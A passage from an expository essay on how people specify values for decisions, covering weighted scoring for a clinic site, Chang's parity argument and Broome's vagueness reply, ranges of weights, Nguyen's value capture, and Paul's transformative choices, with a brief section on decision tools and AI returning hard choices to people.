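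A second decision makes the test harder. In another town, site X scores 80 on access and 40 on cost saving, and site Y scores 50 and 75. The two tie when 30w = 35(1 − w), so w = 7/13, or about 0.54. If the board is equally sure that X is better than Y, only weights between about 0.54 and 0.57 fit both judgments. A member who had lowered the weight to 0.5 to justify B would now have to accept Y. If the board's judgment in the second town required a weight above 0.6, no single weight would fit both, and members would have to give up one of their judgments, add a criterion or stop using a weighted sum.

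Passing this test doesn't show that the board's values are right. Members who undervalue rural patients in every town could reach a consistent equilibrium, and another board could start from different judgments and reach a different one. Rawls's method improves on justifying a single choice because it makes people justify their weights in more than one case, but it still depends on the quality of the judgments they bring to it.

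Some aims also need testing after the choice. In *Value Capture* (2024), C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, draws on Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn which values suit them by living with them for a while. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried to master ever harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from his trips happy. From his interest and boredom, he learned things about his aims that he could not have learned by thinking about them at home.

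It makes sense, then, for an analyst to ask people for a draft of their values before they see the options, ask again after they have examined some, and keep both answers so that anyone can see what changed. When one rule must cover thousands of cases, as with donor lungs, the people writing it can do this with sample cases before the rule takes effect and set a date to review it. A board whose members have strong private interests may still do better to fix its weights in advance. The argument about ends is therefore compatible with stating values, and even with numerical weights that people can revise, but it counts against specifications that claim to be complete or final before anyone has looked at an option.

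### Two careers and a slightly higher salary

Someone who has thought carefully about what she wants may still be unable to rank two options. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) describes a choice between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Neither seems better overall. Chang argues that the two careers cannot be equally good, but a decision tool that gave them the same score would treat them as equal.

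Her small-improvement argument goes as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
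5. So the original careers are not equally good.

The fourth step holds for quantities such as weight. If two bags weigh the same and someone adds a coin to one of them, that bag becomes heavier. But few people agonising between law and philosophy would find that another 500 dollars a year settled the matter.

One reply is that one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Chang answers with an example about taste, where people are hard to contradict. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. She then adds whipped cream to the pie. It tastes better than it did, but still no better than the sorbet. If the cream makes too little difference for her to be sure, she can add more, with some cinnamon. She has all the relevant information about how the desserts taste to her, so ignorance doesn't explain the difficulty. The example makes it hard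 to insist that every such difficulty comes from ignorance, though ignorance may still be the problem with careers, about which people usually know much less.

Chang also rejects the popular explanation that such choices are hard because the values involved have no common unit of measurement. People can often rank things without one. Nobody can say how many slices of pie a lifetime achievement is worth, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's life. The lack of a common unit is therefore not in itself a reason for a decision tool not to rank options.

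Her own explanation is that the options are on a par, which she considers a fourth way two things can compare. She describes each relation by whether the difference between the options favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Does it have any size? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

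Options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of overall value. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a large slice of pie, but an ordinary bowl may be on a par with an ordinary slice. Chang admits she has no precise rule for deciding which options are in the same neighbourhood.

If she is right, the legal career isn't necessarily better overall just because it pays better than the philosophical one and is no worse in any other respect. "No worse" can include being on a par, and in that case the small advantage in pay may not settle the larger comparison. The clinic board can still discard site D, since B has higher measured scores on both of the board's criteria.

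### Whether the comparison is only vague

In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome explained the same cases without a fourth relation. He argued that when neither of two very different things seems better, "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. A borderline bald man is still a borderline case with one more hair, and a slightly higher salary for a lawyer can likewise leave it unclear whether law is the better career. On this view, it was never definitely true that neither career was better, so the small-improvement argument starts from too strong a claim. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza also objects that the argument fails to distinguish options that can't be compared from comparisons that are indeterminate because the words are vague.

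Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for anything else. Imagine a series of legal careers that differ only in salary. Those with the lowest salaries are definitely worse than the philosophical career, and those with the highest are definitely better. Chang believes that for some of those in between, law is definitely neither better nor worse. But the upper edge of this middle zone is presumably vague. Just below the salaries at which law is definitely better, there would be a career that is definitely no worse than philosophy and may or may not be better. Broome thought that such a career is better, because it might be better than philosophy and philosophy is definitely not better than it. If he was right, a vague edge could not exist alongside a definite middle. Since everyone accepts that the comparison is vague somewhere, he concluded that the whole middle is vague.

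Broome has since accepted that the principle behind this argument has counterexamples, although he still thinks the comparison is vague. Elson's *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017) defends the vagueness view without using the principle. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) gives a formal model in which some comparisons are vague, while in others it is definite that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. The two explanations may therefore both be right about different cases.

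Chang objects to another part of Broome's argument, which requires careers to form a smooth series of small changes. Adding to a salary is easy, but it is less clear what would make a life in banking one small step closer to being better than a life in interior design. She also argues that vagueness would make the choice too easy. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle on a definition, and nothing important remains to be decided. She thinks someone who settled a career choice by deciding to use the word "better" a little differently would have missed what made it hard.

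The objection has force, but not every vague question is trivial. Doctors and lawyers have to decide when a patient counts as dead, and the difficulty of drawing that line does not justify flipping a coin. People may take a vague choice seriously because a great deal depends on the result. On either account, a tool that prints totals of 64.2 and 64.8 for two careers is too precise.

### Returning hard choices to people

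Chang and Broome's disagreement matters more once someone has to choose. Chang thinks that a person whose options are on a par can commit to one of them. If she commits to philosophy for its intellectual excitement, she gives herself a new reason to choose it, which may make it the better option for her. She can also drift, for instance by going to law school because it is easiest or would please her parents. Chang considers both responses rational, but thinks only commitment makes the person the author of her own reasons.

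The view that someone can create a reason by an act of will explains an otherwise awkward sequence of decisions, though critics may find it strange. Suppose a woman turns down a legal job paying 82,000 dollars for a post in philosophy that she considers on a par with it. A month later, she leaves the post for the same legal job at 80,000 dollars, which also seems on a par with philosophy. Neither decision looks wrong, but together they have cost her 2,000 dollars a year. Committing herself to philosophy the first time would have given her a reason to refuse the second offer, which she would lack if she had merely drifted into the post.

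A machine that makes many decisions in a row could repeat this mistake. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that parity is harder for robots to handle than "better than" or "equal to" because it is not transitive. For example, a career in philosophy can be on a par with each of two legal jobs even though one of those jobs is better than the other. They also argue that a fully autonomous robot cannot resolve such a choice by committing itself to an option, as Chang recommends for people.

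Chang has turned these ideas into proposals for AI design. In an essay for the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI systems treat values as if they were quantities such as length. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang criticised weighting criteria and adjusting the weights until the results look acceptable, because this assumes that one of two options must always be better or the two must be equal. She also argued that a machine might predict what someone would commit to, but that the prediction is no substitute for the person's commitment. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values.

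Chang's remedy is for the machine to recognise hard choices and give them back to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she distinguishes this from designs in which software reports uncertainty. She thinks a machine should not pick at random between options that are on a par, although this is acceptable when it is uncertain or the comparison is vague or impossible, unless something else favours one option.

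*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project that applies the idea to a recruitment tool. When two candidates are on a par, the tool alerts the hiring committee, whose members say which values matter most in this case. Their answer settles the appointment and changes how the tool treats later candidates. The team is also making a prototype app that would guide people through personal choices and ask what they are willing to commit to. The project was planned for one year and used simplified models, so it provides a design to test but not yet evidence that committees choose better.

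A committee might commit to originality when choosing one researcher without wanting originality to count for more in every later appointment. If the tool carries that commitment forward as a general weight, it turns a decision about one case into a standing rule. The designers could reduce this risk by asking the committee which later decisions the commitment should apply to.

Recognising the hard cases may also be difficult. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify them. These agents can find an efficient frontier, but it looks the same whether people would find two options on it easy to rank, equal or on a par. Wang also thinks human involvement is not enough for many kinds of decision. In allocating donor lungs, for example, the rule itself has to settle the hard cases.

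### A range of weights for the clinic

Analysts can avoid false precision more simply by using a range of weights. They rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range, and otherwise leave the comparison open. The economist Amartya Sen proposed such a rule in 1970 for comparing gains and losses to different people.

If the clinic board can agree only that the weight on access lies between 0.4 and 0.6, comparing the sites at those two weights is enough, because each site's total changes in a straight line as the weight changes.

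| Comparison | Lead at w = 0.4 | Lead at w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −12 | 2 | Open |
| A over C | −13 | 8 | Open |
| B over C | −1 | 6 | Open |
| B over D | 10 | 10 | B is better |

The range rules out D but leaves A, B and C open. It also reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument. If A's cost saving rises by one point, the improved site is better than the original A at every weight. But it still trails B by 11.4 points at one end of the range and leads it by 2.4 at the other, so the improvement does not settle the choice. A program can therefore represent a comparison that is neither a win nor a tie.

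If the board can narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, B comes first throughout. If it can't, a cautious board might still choose B, because B is never more than two points behind the best site, while A can be 13 points behind and C eight. That choice adds another value judgment, that avoiding a large mistake matters more than getting the best possible result.

A range has exact ends, so setting one requires some of the precision it was meant to avoid. If the upper limit is 0.58, A remains an option, but if it is 0.57, B scores higher than A across the whole range and A is ruled out. A board that could not choose between weights of 0.5 and 0.55 may find it no easier to choose between these limits, though the analyst can at least show members which limits make a difference. The calculation also assumes that weighted sums are appropriate, and it cannot show whether a comparison is open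 because members disagree, lack information, find the standard vague or regard the sites as on a par.

Chang's and Broome's arguments are therefore both reasons not to treat numerical weights as exact or rankings as complete. Both arguments still allow people to name criteria, rule out options that are worse on all of them, or state a range. Some choices will remain open after people have said everything they can about their values, and the tool should show them which ones.

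### When a simple measure replaces the value

A measure can also change what people want. On holiday, two friends of Nguyen's relative refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the daily step target on their Fitbits. They had a clear score for walking but none for the opera, and Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

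Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when a person or group with rich or still developing values encounters a simplified public expression of them and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes the last stage as when "the simplified version takes over." People may agree to this. Many, for example, buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation. Nguyen objects mainly that they end up with a value someone else designed for general use.

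His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied rankings of American law schools. Before the magazine US News and World Report began publishing them, students often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions, such as preparing students for corporate work or serving poor communities. Afterwards, most students aimed to enter the highest-ranked school they could, and many schools abandoned their missions to improve their rank. Schools lost applicants and donations when they fell in the rankings, so incentives can explain their behaviour. Employers also used the rankings, which explains some of the students' behaviour, but Espeland and Sauder found that most students seemed to care about rank directly.

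Nguyen thinks institutional measures are especially likely to fit people badly because they must work for strangers. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only locals could judge its size. An acre is the same everywhere, so distant officials can use it, but they cannot tell from it how many people the land will feed. The step count and the grade average are useful for the same reason, and leave out the same kind of local detail.

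People can revise a measure that doesn't serve them, and Nguyen allows for this. He does not call it value capture when someone keeps a proxy under control, for example by counting steps for a few months, asking whether she feels healthier, and changing the target if she doesn't. But this leaves open whether people who could revise their measures actually do so.

Nguyen gives some reasons to doubt it. Numbers are easy to understand and to defend to others, and people tend to trust what they find easy to understand. He has also heard from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that purpose, though he does not estimate how often this happens. A more public example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, which came with a long report explaining how much it oversimplified.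 According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although no reward depended on it. A warning published with a score may therefore do little to stop people from pursuing the score for its own sake.

It also matters who can revise the weights. The clinic board can change its own in an afternoon, and the American transplant network corrected the points for blood type within seven months. A patient cannot change the lung score, and a law student cannot change the magazine's formula. The student can only decide how much attention to give it, which is harder when other people's decisions depend on it.

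People who control a measure may still revise it badly if they have let it define success. Nguyen describes how an academic can still say he cares about truth while judging every article by its citation count. A clinic board could do the same with "access" if it measured access by travel time and reviewed the policy each year by checking whether travel times had fallen. The board would never learn that patients were staying away because the new clinic had no interpreter. A useful review has to include evidence other than the measure itself, such as interviews with people who did not come.

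Helping to write the measure offers only partial protection. Nguyen once joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. In his slightly fictionalised account, the members agreed on targets of 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to see more creative work, but nobody could track creativity from year to year, so it was not a target. He calls this value swamping. The members chose the targets themselves, but they left out whatever they could not count because a large group had to act on the targets. Something similar may have happened at the Pittsburgh food charity, where the researchers used only criteria with reliable data.

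Nguyen accepts this loss when people need to act together on a large scale, as in reducing carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He sees much less reason for everyone to share a measure of fitness or of a good family life, and wants people to keep some values at each scale. His argument is strongest against numerical measures that people adopt from elsewhere and stop questioning. Verbal slogans could have a similar effect if people adopted them unchanged. But when a person writes down in her own words what she wants from exercise, and rereads it after a month with a Fitbit, the explicit statement helps protect her richer value from capture.

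### Choices that change the person who makes them

Some decisions change people's values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices where a person cannot know what the outcome will be like until she experiences it, and where the experience may change what she cares about most. Paul's central example was having a first child. A woman who values quiet and travel may care much less about both once she is a mother.

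Paul argued that this undermines the usual advice to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be and choose the best. The woman can't imagine parenthood well enough to judge it, and even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to use her present values or the ones she would have as a mother. Paul suggested she instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like, including who she would become.

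In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa answered the problem of imagination by arguing that people can form reasonable expectations about an experience from the testimony of others who have had it. Someone can judge that a broken leg would be bad without having broken one. Paul worries that a woman who decided whether to have a child only from statistics about other mothers would be ignoring her own point of view. But she can use their reports as evidence and still decide for herself what to make of them.

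Evidence from other people does not settle which of a person's values should count. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a calculation for this, which gives weight to the person's present and future selves. In an invented example with only two selves, a woman choosing between lives rates each from 0 to 100 as she sees it now, and good evidence shows how she would rate it after living it.

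| | Rating now | Rating after living that life |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 40 | 90 |
| Remaining childless | 60 | 70 |

If her present self gets a weight of s and her future self gets 1 − s, having a child scores 40s + 90(1 − s) and remaining childless scores 60s + 70(1 − s). The two tie at s = 0.5. With more weight on the present, she should remain childless, and with more on the future, she should have a child. The calculation reduces the disagreement between the two selves to the value of s, but she has to choose that value, and she chooses it as her present self. It also assumes that both selves use the scale in the same way, although a mother may give a score of 90 partly because people tend to grow attached to the lives they have.

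Paul's problem hardly affects the clinic board, whose members will probably have much the same values whichever site they pick. It is more serious for some medical decisions. A patient who rates life with a colostomy before surgery is predicting how she will feel after months of living with one, and she may end up minding the bag less than she expected. A values exercise could put her rating next to ratings from people who have lived with a colostomy for a year, and let her decide how much weight to give theirs.

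The problem is therefore a reason not to treat a rating made before such a change as final, or as a complete account of what will matter to her. She can still state what she cares about now, and her doctors need to know it. If she says she wants to keep swimming, for example, they can tell her whether other patients do, a factual question she can settle before the operation.
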